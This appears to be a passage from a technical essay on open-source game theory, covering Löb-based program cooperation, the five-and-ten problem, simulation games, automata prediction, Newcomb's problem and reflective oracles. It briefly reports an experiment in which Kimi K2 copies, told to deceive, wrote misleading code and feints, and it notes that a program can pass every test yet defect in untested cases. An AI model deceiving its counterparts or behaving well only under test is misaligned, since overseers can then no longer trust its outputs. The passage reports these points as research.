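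*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the method fails with more than two players because a program can't run more than one simulation without risking endless recursion. With three players, each program might have to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, it would start 1.9 new programs on average, and about 95% of the time the simulations would never end. Raising ε to one half would make the simulations end, but each program would then cooperate half the time without simulating anyone.

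### Searching for a proof

A program can also learn what its opponent will do by reasoning about the opponent's code without running it. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, which is also waiting. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles the question. Let □*A* stand for "*A* has a proof in Peano arithmetic", the standard axioms for whole numbers. Since we can encode texts and proofs as numbers, □*A* is itself a statement of arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

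> If Peano arithmetic proves □*A* → *A*, then it proves *A*.

According to the theorem, arithmetic proves □*A* → *A* only for statements *A* that it can already prove. We might have expected it to do so for every *A*, since a proof of *A* ought to make *A* true. The reasoning uses a sentence *S* equivalent to □*S* → *A* ("if *S* has a proof, then *A*"). Arithmetic can construct such a sentence, much as a program can obtain its own text.

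1. If *S* has a proof, so does □*S* → *A*, because the two are equivalent.
2. If *S* has a proof, arithmetic can check that proof, so □*S* has a proof as well.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of *A*. So □*S* → □*A*.
4. By assumption, □*A* → *A*. So □*S* → *A*.
5. This is equivalent to *S*, so we have just proved *S*. Arithmetic can check that proof too, which gives □*S*, and *A* then follows from step 4.

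Now let *A* be "Even's FairBot cooperates" and *B* be "Odd's FairBot cooperates". Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof that they do to Vladimir Slepnev. Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*, from the texts of the two programs.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*), from line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
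4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), from lines 3 and 2.
5. *A* and *B*, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The proof is finite because it treats the whole loop as one statement instead of following the chain of Even reasoning about Odd reasoning about Even. The two programs don't need to have the same text or use the same proof system.

Mutual defection also looks like a consistent forecast for two FairBots, since each would defect if neither found a proof. Which forecast is correct depends on which action requires a proof. CupodBot reverses the rule, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. If we replace "cooperates" with "defects" in the five lines above, they prove that two CupodBots defect. So the programs determine an outcome that the payoffs leave open in the telephone example, but only because someone designed them to favour one outcome.

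### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let □ₖ*A* mean that *A* has a proof of at most *k* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. If arithmetic proves that

□_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*

then there is some threshold above which it proves *p*(*k*) for every *k*. The limit *f*(*k*) has to grow fast enough, which for an efficient proof system means faster than the logarithm of *k*.

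For two FairBots that each search proofs of up to *k* characters, *p*(*k*) is "both cooperate" and *f*(*k*) is *k*. The proof has to mention *k*, but writing a number takes only about as many characters as it has digits, such as seven for a million, so the proof soon fits within the limit as *k* grows. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. He also extended the result to pairs of different programs, provided each cooperates when it finds a proof within a limit that allows for the length of the opponent's text.

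The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, so nobody can yet tell a programmer how long a search is needed.

Nobody had proved what happens when FairBot with a length limit meets CupodBot until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The proof works by swapping the two actions. The swap turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect, which is impossible in a sound proof system. So both searches fail. CupodBot cooperates, but FairBot fails to prove this, so FairBot defects and earns 3.

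Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check this result and the cooperation of two FairBots. The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown because it may be hard to prove that a bot's search fails. Suppose an opponent searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, and defects only if it finds one. Against FairBot the search fails, so the opponent cooperates. But FairBot can prove this only by proving that the search fails, and that proof could be longer than the search. Whether it fits within FairBot's limit depends on an unsolved problem about proof lengths.

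FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against the unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and itself. This second proof needs a stronger proof system, which assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption, PrudentBot couldn't prove that an opponent's search for a proof of a false statement will fail.

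FairBot can also cooperate with Oesterheld's program. If FairBot proves that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and Oesterheld's program then cooperates either at random or by copying FairBot. Löb's theorem applies to statements of this form, so the proof exists. A more practical problem, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes, is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even though a program could still simulate the network.

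### Five dollars or ten

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two copies of it cooperate with each other. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so this one is automatically true if the program defects. That causes no problem, because a program that finds the proof cooperates.

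An agent that compares its options has to work out what would follow from actions it won't take, and this reasoning can mislead it even when no other agent is involved. *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it proves that one option earns more, it takes that one. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

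Let *S* now be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Suppose the agent looks for a proof of *S* first:

1. If *S* has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of *S* is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So □*S* → *S*, and the agent's proof system can prove this from the agent's program.
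5. By Löb's theorem, *S* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this a spurious proof. The agent has made no logical mistake, and thinking for longer won't help. The agent has treated "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a prediction of what taking the $10 would lead to, but the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Ordinary conditional probability fails too, because if the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the expected payoff of taking it means dividing by zero.

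Several repairs have drawbacks of their own:

- **Shorter proofs first.** The agent can easily prove that taking the $10 earns $10, so it would find that proof before the spurious one. But if the consequences of an action are harder to work out, the spurious proof may be the shorter one.
- **Uncertainty about itself.** An agent might allow for the chance that a cosmic ray will damage its circuits. It can then imagine turning right when it normally turns left, but only as something a broken agent would do. It may avoid the right-hand road because it associates it with being broken.
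- **Random exploration.** If the agent sometimes takes each option at random, it can learn what the options really earn. This requires many similar choices, and some of the random ones will be costly. It is no help with a decision the agent faces only once.
- **Defying proofs about itself.** The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. A proof that the $10 earns $0 would combine with the easy proof that it earns $10 to show that the agent never takes it. The agent would then take it, so a sound proof system can't contain the spurious proof. But this search has to cover longer proofs than the main one, and an agent with a faulty proof system might do something terrible because it had "proved" that it wouldn't.

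The last repair makes the agent contrary on purpose, so that it can't rule out any of its options in advance. This is close to what Levi required of anyone who deliberates.

### Paying to look

The regress disappears if only one player can simulate the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines how often a player would simulate the other if doing so had a cost. In one example, Alice has $100,000 and can trust a company's AI assistant to invest it. If the company has instructed the AI to cooperate, each side gains $25,000. If it has instructed the AI to defect, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her $100,000. Without simulation, the company defects with high probability and Alice does not invest.

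Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI first, and the AI can't tell that this is a test. The old equilibrium survives, but a better one appears. Let *t* be the chance that Alice trusts the AI without testing it, and *d* the chance that the company has told it to defect. In thousands of dollars, each side is indifferent when

Company: 25 = 150*t*
Alice: 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25(1 − *d*) − 7

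So *t* is 1/6 and *d* is 7%. Alice tests the AI five times out of six and gains $16,250 on average, while the company gains $25,000. If the test cost only $1,000, Alice would test just as often, because the cost doesn't enter the company's equation, but the company would defect only 1% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues find that in a zero-sum game, simulation benefits only the player who simulates. In other games, it can make both players worse off when their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private.

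In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the same three researchers let both players watch a simulation of their game before acting. A single simulation doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have watched it know that they are in the real game and that nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect.

The result changes if the simulated players can also watch a simulation, and so on down, with a 1% chance at each level that the device fails to start another. A player about to act then can't tell whether it is real or a simulation being watched. Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a lower level. Defecting gains 1 if the player is real, which has a probability of 1%. Otherwise, the players above see the defection and defect too, and the real version of the player loses 1. Defecting therefore lowers the player's payoff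 by 0.98 on average.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to a repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Because everyone watches the same chain of simulations, it works with any number of players, unlike Oesterheld's program. But it has the many equilibria of a repeated game, and the players still have to know which one they are in. Some equilibria are unfair. In one, a player must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten.

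### What real programs do

All these arrangements depend on a player being unable to change its behaviour without the other noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can make such changes undetected, they are back in the original game, with its ordinary equilibria. For example, a program that passes every test its opponent can run may still defect in a situation the tests didn't cover.

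Duclaux and colleagues also studied a population of eight programs, including FairBot and CupodBot, in which programs that earned more became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. The programs generally cooperated less when they could read each other less fully. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the proof-based programs' actions mathematically because running the proof searches would take far too long. They also had to assume answers for a few pairings that depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths.

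Language models can read programs without proving anything about them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. None of these strategies predicted the model reading it, so the test measures how well models read programs but doesn't cover mutual prediction.

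In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches. Each copy could read the other's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could also read each other during play. Some copies had instructions to deceive their opponents, including through misleading code. They wrote programs with feints and attempts at exploitation, but didn't earn substantially more than their opponents.

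## When a more powerful modeller can predict a weaker one

The language models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's first test had a large advantage over the strategies whose code they read, because the strategies couldn't read the models. A modeller can get the same advantage by being so much more powerful than its target that the target lacks the time or memory to work out what the modeller expects. How much more powerful it must be depends mainly on whether it already knows the target's program or has to learn it by watching the target.

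### Who finishes first

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that no amount of power lets a predictor reliably forecast a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. He assumed that the chooser knows everything the predictor knows about him and can do the same calculations. The chooser therefore works out any forecast the predictor's information implies and does something else, so the information implies either a false forecast or none at all.

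In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that this argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time for their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough time to finish its calculation, and the failure is certain only if the chooser had enough time to repeat that calculation. But the time each needs depends on how long the other takes, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think both can have enough.

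Suppose the predictor and the chooser each replay the other's reasoning step by step, and setting up the replay takes 1,000 extra steps. If the chooser has 1,000,000 steps before he must decide, a predictor with 1,001,000 steps, only 0.1% more, can finish. The chooser would need 1,002,000 steps to repeat the predictor's calculation, so he runs out partway and falls back on some default, which the predictor has already predicted. If the chooser instead has 1,100,000 steps and the predictor still has 1,001,000, the predictor runs out and has to guess, and the chooser works out the guess and chooses differently.

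Shortcuts could help either the predictor or the chooser, but not both at once. If the chooser worked out the predictor's forecast before choosing, he would defy it and make it wrong.

Lewis and Richardson trace Scriven's mistake to an ambiguity in the claim that the predictor and the chooser can both do enough calculation. A sufficiently powerful predictor can finish its calculations against any given chooser, and the same is true with the roles reversed, but it doesn't follow that both can finish against each other. Scriven needs to show that there is one chooser no predictor could predict, but he has shown only that for every predictor there is some chooser it can't predict.

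Scriven could let the chooser delay his decision until he has finished calculating, however long that takes. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then take as long as necessary too. If either finished, the other could also finish, but Lewis and Richardson have denied that both can. So neither would finish, and the chooser would never choose.

When the predictor and the chooser have the same deadline, the one that computes faster can complete more steps. *Free will and speed of computation* (I. J. Good, 1971) is a short paper on this subject. A predictor that has to act early needs a bigger speed advantage. If the chooser will think for an hour and the predictor must commit after ten minutes, the predictor has to work more than six times as fast. It also has to know in advance anything the chooser will see or hear during the rest of the hour.

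### Secret forecasts

A predictor can try to avoid defiance by keeping its forecast secret. Scriven didn't think this answered his argument, because his chooser can work out the forecast without being told. He wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." But he accepted that the predictor can succeed if it has information the chooser lacks. Lewis and Richardson replied that it can also succeed if the chooser has all the information but can't finish the calculation.

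Acting on a secret forecast may reveal it, as *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* points out. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent reads a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The agent hasn't announced a forecast, but the driver can tell from the refusal that the agent expects another crash, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with secret information to save it until using it would bring a large gain.

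Acting on a secret forecast can quickly reveal it. In matching pennies, if Even always forecasts Odd's choice correctly and acts on the forecast, Odd loses every round. A player who was only guessing would win ten rounds in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, so Odd soon has good reason to suspect that Even is predicting it.

Whether Odd can prevent this depends on how it responds. Suppose its program includes the rule "after ten losses in a row, start alternating". A modeller that knows the program will predict the switch and keep winning. If the rule is instead "after ten losses in a row, start tossing a coin", the modeller can predict only that it will stop winning.

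### Machines with a fixed number of states

A modeller that doesn't know its target's program needs much more than a 0.1% lead. To measure how much more, game theorists use finite automata, which are machines that play a strategy using a fixed number of internal states. The machine starts in a particular state. Each state specifies an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's last action. For example, a player who shows heads until the opponent shows tails, and then shows tails forever, needs two states.

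The machine's only memory is which state it is in. A machine with a million states can store only about 20 yes-or-no facts, because 20 such facts have about a million possible combinations. So a huge increase in the number of states may add only a modest amount of memory.

Suppose Odd's machine has *k* states and Even's has a larger number, *m*. Each player picks a machine before the first round, possibly at random, but the machines themselves are deterministic. The machines then play forever, and each player cares about their own average payoff. There are only *km* combinations of states, so one eventually recurs, and from then on the machines repeat the same cycle.

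If Odd's machine and its starting state were known in advance, Even could run a copy and match every coin with just *k* states. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, also considers the case where only the starting state is unknown. In that case, *k*² states are enough for Even to win every round from some point on, and his tests on machines with up to four states suggest that *k* might be enough. Even therefore needs most of its extra memory to identify Odd's machine.

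### A little more memory gains nothing

Ben-Porath (1991) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that in any zero-sum game, Even gains no lasting advantage if *m* is only polynomial in *k*, such as *k*² or *k*¹⁰. As both machines grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, which is 0 in matching pennies. The same is true whenever log *m* becomes negligible compared with *k*.

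Odd can defend itself by tossing a fair coin *k* times before the first round, recording the results and showing them in order over and over again. This takes one state per coin. Suppose *k* is 1,000 and Even has a million states:

1. Even's state at the start of a block of 1,000 rounds determines how it will respond to Odd's coins throughout the block.
2. Whatever Even's way of responding, it has only about a 1 in 7 billion chance of winning 600 or more rounds against 1,000 random coins.
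3. Even has a million possible starting states, so the chance that any of them would win 600 rounds is at most a million times as high, or about 1 in 7,000.
4. Odd shows the same coins in every block. If none of the starting states can win 600 rounds in the first block, none of them ever will.

Even has a thousand times as many states as Odd, yet Odd almost certainly keeps Even's win rate below 60% forever. Anyone who had written down Odd's first 1,000 coins could predict every coin from round 1,001 onwards. But Even can't store that record, because doing so would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states and Even has only a million.

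### How much memory is enough

With somewhat more than 2^*k* states, Even can win almost every round in the long run. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, proves this with a machine that stores a long list of random guesses and tries them in turn:

1. Even guesses Odd's next *k* coins and shows them one at a time.
2. As long as the guesses are right, Even's coin is always the same as Odd's, so Odd's next state depends only on its current one. After *k* correct guesses, Odd must have returned to a state it was in during those *k* rounds.
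3. Even has also guessed which of those rounds it was. If this guess is right as well, Even can repeat its coins from that round onwards, and Odd will keep going round the same loop. Even then wins every round.
4. If any guess is wrong, Even moves on to the next one on its list.

All *k* coins are right with probability 1/2^*k*, and the loop guess is right with probability at least 1/*k*. Even therefore needs up to *k* × 2^*k* attempts on average. For *k* = 20, that is about 21 million attempts. Most fail within a coin or two, so together they take about 42 million rounds, or 16 months at one round per second. Each attempt uses *k* states, so a list of 21 million attempts needs about 420 million states. With five times as many states, Even has a better than 99% chance of finding a successful guess before the list runs out.

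Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, worked out how fast *m* must grow for Even to predict Odd effectively. Neyman, in *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, explains that effective prediction means being able to best-respond in most rounds, with high probability, whatever the payoffs are. Let *a* be the number of actions available to the player with fewer of them. The condition is that, as *k* grows,

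lim inf (log *m*)/*k* ≥ log *a*

so *m* has to be roughly *a*^*k* or more. In matching pennies this is 2^*k*. It would still be 2^*k* if Odd had ten actions and Even had two, because Even needs to guess only which of its own two actions is the better response. For some payoff tables, less memory is enough, and Neyman and Spencer leave open how much less.

Neyman and Spencer proved that Even's results don't improve suddenly at 2^*k* states. For large *k*, an Even with about 1.999^*k* states still wins nearly every round, because it can save memory by accepting a few losses. For example, suppose Odd just repeats *k* fixed coin flips and Even accepts missing 1% of them. A list with a close enough match for every possible sequence needs only about 1.89^*k* entries. Nobody knows exactly how well Even can do with far fewer states than 2^*k*.

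The theorem is asymptotic (it describes what happens as *k* grows without limit), so it doesn't imply that 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states are enough to predict a 20-state machine. Neyman's shorter list takes *k*² × 2^*k* states. For *k* = 20, that is about 2^28.6, so the exponent is 43% larger than *k*. For *k* = 1,000, the exponent is only 2% larger.

Makarov sets a stricter requirement, that a single machine, chosen without randomness, must win all but finitely many rounds against every *k*-state opponent. This gives a lower limit on Even's size that applies to small machines too. While Odd's machine is losing, it might loop through all its states and show any pattern of *k* coins. Even needs a loop of at least *k* states for each pattern that isn't a shorter one repeated. Patterns that differ only in where they start count as one. These loops can't share states, because each state of Even's machine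 has only one successor after a win. For *k* = 20, there are 52,377 such patterns, so Even needs at least 1,047,540 states.

Makarov also proved that 2^*k* times some polynomial in *k* is enough. The older method, due to Ben-Porath, goes through every machine Odd might have and rules each one out when Odd makes a move that machine wouldn't have made. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁹ possible machines with 20 states. But Even needs to know only what Odd does while losing, since Odd's response to a win doesn't matter if it never wins. That leaves at most 42 million cases. The proof puts these cases in random order and shows that some order must work, so it establishes that a suitable machine exists without identifying one.

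For a 20-state Odd, the figures compare as follows:

| What Even knows about Odd | Even's method | States that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Its machine and starting state** | Run a copy | 20 |
| **Its machine only** | Makarov's | 400 |
| **Its size only** | Neyman's random guesses, with a 99% chance of success | about 2 billion |
| **Its size only** | Ben-Porath's check of every machine | about 5 × 10⁶⁰ |

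### Memory against time

With unlimited memory, Even can learn much faster. It can list every machine that Odd might have, and in each round show the side of the coin that most of the machines still on the list would show. Whenever Even loses, at least half the machines on the list were wrong, and Even crosses them off. There are fewer than 2¹⁹⁸ machines with 20 states, so Even loses at most 197 rounds, however long they play. With the random guesses in Neyman's method, Even would lose millions.

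The maximum number of losses grows in proportion to *k* log *k*. Neyman and Spencer cite a matching result from *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000), that a sufficiently powerful Even can exploit Odd almost fully if the number of rounds is much larger than *k* log *k*. Neyman conjectured that with far fewer rounds than *k* log *k*, an Even with unlimited memory would still gain almost nothing.

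A target that only repeats a fixed sequence is easier to learn. If the sequence repeats after at most *n* coins, the first 2*n* coins are enough to determine the rest. But Peretz (2013), in *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata*, shows that even finding out when the sequence starts to repeat can take a lot of time or memory. For a machine that doesn't use chance, the number of rounds multiplied by the number of bits of memory must be at least some constant times *n*², so a machine with half the memory may need twice as long. A machine picked at random from a suitable set can avoid this limit, finding the exact cycle length in about 4*n* rounds with memory roughly proportional to √(*n* log *n*) and a chance of error below 1/*n*.

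### A coin that no modeller can beat

Even's success depends on more than its size. Odd's machine responds to the coins that Even has already shown, but it is too small to work out what Even will show next. Odd also keeps the same machine long enough for Even to learn it. If Odd could switch to a new, randomly chosen machine every 20 rounds, Even would have to start learning again each time.

Most importantly, Odd's machine doesn't use chance once play has begun. Suppose Odd instead tosses a fair coin in every round. If Even shows heads with probability *q*, the coins match with probability

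½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½

whatever *q* is, and however Even chose it. Odd needs only one state for this, because it has nothing to remember. Neyman notes that some one-state machines that randomize in every round can't be replaced by any random choice among machines that don't. A 1,000-state Odd that tosses 1,000 coins beforehand will eventually lose to a big enough modeller, but a one-state Odd that tosses a coin each time never will. Even can still forecast the coin correctly as 50% heads, but it can't make any money from the forecast.

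Lewis and Richardson point out that a person who chooses by tossing a coin is only as unpredictable as the coin. So the coin can't establish Scriven's claim that human behaviour is unpredictable for a reason of its own. Choosing at random also lets a predictor who guesses among *n* options be right 1/*n* of the time, whereas a chooser who could work out the forecast could always avoid it. Scriven calculates that if surprising the predictor is worth *u*, working out the forecast is worth *u*/*n* more than choosing at random.

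Computer programs often use a pseudo-random generator instead of a coin. The generator turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long stream of digits that look random. If Even knows the generator and the seed is 20 bits long, there are only about a million possible streams, and after seeing about 30 of Odd's coins, Even can probably rule out all but one. A 128-bit seed allows about 3 × 10³⁸ streams, too many for any existing computer to try. With a good generator, Odd can therefore use the same program against two modellers and be predictable only to the one with enormously more computing power.

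### A learner outside its own list

An Even that can beat every *k*-state machine cannot beat every machine of its own size. By Ben-Porath's theorem, its average payoff against an opponent with *m* states is close to 0 when *m* is large, and it would need about 2^*m* states to do much better. Level-k players are similarly limited, since each can model only players who reason fewer steps than it does.

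The same is true of Bayesian learners, by the halving argument behind the grain of truth. Suppose a learner gives some positive probability to each target on a list. A contrary target works out the learner's forecast in each round and shows the less likely coin, so each round at least halves the probability that the learner gives to the sequence of coins so far. If the contrary target were on the list, that probability could never fall below the probability the learner initially gave the target, so the target can't be on the list.

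The contrary target does little more than run the learner and reverse the result, so if the learner is a program, the contrary target is too. If the list contains every program, the contrary target can't be a program, so the learner can't be one either.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a learner of this kind. It gives positive probability to every environment that a program could produce, with more for those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If its opponent in matching pennies is a program, AIXI's forecasts of that opponent become accurate. But no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so AIXI isn't among the environments it considers. If two copies of AIXI played each other, each would face an opponent it had ruled out, and the guarantee of accurate forecasts would no longer apply.

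AIXI doesn't need a self-model to deal with weaker opponents. For each possible action, it forecasts what it will observe if it takes that action, and it calculates its own action separately. This works because the program it is playing against can't carry out AIXI's calculation.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is about how a weaker agent should choose when a stronger one has already predicted its choice. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or just the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

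Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent who takes only the opaque box receives $990,000 on average, and an agent who takes both receives $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. It makes the same recommendation whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, the point at which the two averages are equal.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Unlike the man in Damascus, the agent can follow this advice without forecasting its own choice, because taking both boxes is better whatever it expects to do.

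The predictor can be this reliable only if the agent can't work out the forecast and doesn't choose at random. Nozick dealt with randomness by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will toss a coin.

### When the agent can simulate its predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the predictor can run for a million steps and the agent for a billion. The predictor can't simulate the agent's whole decision, but it can read the agent's program and reason about how the agent decides. The agent can simulate the predictor in full.

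1. The agent runs the predictor and learns what is in the opaque box.
2. It now treats the contents as settled. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can tell from the agent's method that it will do this whatever it finds. So the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent finds that the box is empty, takes both and receives $1,000.

A much simpler agent that always takes only the opaque box would receive $1,000,000, because the predictor could easily predict its choice. The powerful agent was right about the predictor and the boxes, but its ability to look cost it $999,000 because the predictor knew how it would use what it saw.

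A contrary agent takes both boxes if it finds that the predictor expects it to take one, and only the opaque box if it finds that the predictor expects it to take both. It would prove the predictor wrong every time. But if the predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it can't make a correct forecast, the agent takes only that box and gets nothing.

The powerful agent could get the million by settling on a rule before it runs the predictor, such as "take only the opaque box, whatever I find". It would have to keep to the rule even after learning that the million was there, when taking both boxes would earn another $1,000. The rule would be useless if the predictor could tell that the agent might abandon it.

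### Must the larger agent win?

In a zero-sum game, extra computing power can't leave a player worse off in this way. A player can always fall back on the equilibrium mixture, whose guarantee doesn't depend on what the opponent knows. In other games, a small program can benefit from a larger one's ability to predict it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The larger program's payoff comes first:

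| | Small program swerves | Small program goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger program swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Larger program goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the small program always goes straight. The larger program reads it, predicts that it won't swerve, and swerves to avoid a crash. The larger program gets 1 and the small one gets 3, although the small program didn't predict anything.

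The larger program could refuse to give way to programs like this. Once it faces one, refusing gets it 0 instead of 1, because both programs crash. But if the small program's designer had expected the larger program to refuse, she would have done better to write a program that swerves, which would have got 1 instead of 0, and the larger program would have got 3. So both scores depend on what the small program's designer believed about the larger program when she wrote hers. The larger program can't change that belief after the small program is finished, however much computing power it has.

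## Agents of equal power that share a consistent forecast

A program that is much bigger than its opponent can predict it by running its code or learning patterns in its behaviour. Two programs of equal power can't both do this, and making both more powerful doesn't help. Suppose Even has a device that solves Turing's halting problem. Even can then predict any ordinary program. But if Odd has the same device, Odd is no longer an ordinary program, and Even can't in general use the device to predict what Odd will do.

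*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a device, called a reflective oracle, that works for agents of equal power. In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical component that gives a program answers it couldn't calculate for itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

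### What the oracle has to answer

A query consists of a program *M* and a fraction *p* between 0 and 1. *M* may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. The question is whether *M* outputs 1 with probability above *p*. If *M* is certain to finish and to output 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is above *p*, the oracle must answer yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, it must answer no.
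- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, with any odds.

For example, if *M* tosses a fair coin, the oracle must answer yes at *p* = 0.4 and no at *p* = 0.6, but may give either answer at *p* = 0.5. It draws each answer independently, so a program that repeats a question may get a different answer. A program can estimate any probability by halving the range with each question, and ten questions are enough to come within a thousandth. But it can never establish that the probability is exactly 0.5.

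Some programs never finish. Suppose *M* outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any *p* below 30% and no for any *p* above 50%. It can switch from yes to no anywhere between those values, as if it had divided the 20% chance of running forever between the two outputs.

Consulting the oracle takes one step, however long *M* would run. Even and Odd can therefore each ask about the other without starting an endless chain of simulated copies.

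### The contrary program

Let *D* ask the oracle whether *D* itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, *D* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. There are three cases:

1. If *r* is below 1/2, *D* outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so *r* would have to be 1.
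2. If *r* is above 1/2, *D* outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so *r* would have to be 0.
3. If *r* is 1/2, *D* outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Only the third case is consistent. *D* still does the opposite of every answer it gets, but the rules allow both answers, so neither is a mistake. The probability of each answer depends on the question. If the question is whether *D* outputs 1 with probability above 0.7, the oracle has to answer yes 30% of the time.

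*D* could instead ask the same question 1,001 times and go against the majority. This fails too, because the chance that most answers are yes rises smoothly with *r* and is 1/2 when *r* is 1/2, so *r* = 1/2 is still consistent. *D* gets only a sample of answers, never *r* itself. If it could read *r* directly, it could output 0 whenever *r* was at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and no value of *r* would be consistent.

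### Why such an oracle exists

The contrary electorate had no consistent forecast because the result jumped past the point where it would have equalled the forecast. The oracle's answer also jumps, from always no to always yes, as a program's probability of outputting 1 rises past *p*. But when that probability is exactly *p*, the rules allow the oracle to answer yes with any probability from 0 to 1.

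To prove that an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues start with two infinite lists. One gives the oracle's chance of answering yes to each query, and the other gives each program's chance of outputting 1. The lists may be inconsistent, so they revise them as follows:

1. For each query, compare the program's listed chance with *p*. Change the oracle's chance of answering yes to 1 if the program's chance is higher and to 0 if it is lower. If they are equal, any value is allowed.
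2. For each program that has stopped, set its chance to 1 or 0 according to its output.
3. For each other program, look at what it could become after one more step, such as a coin toss or an answer from the oracle. Set its chance to the average of the chances listed for those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

A pair of lists that this procedure can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. The first step sometimes allows a range of values instead of a single one, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem does, provided the allowed values always form a convex set and the range doesn't suddenly lose values as the lists change. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

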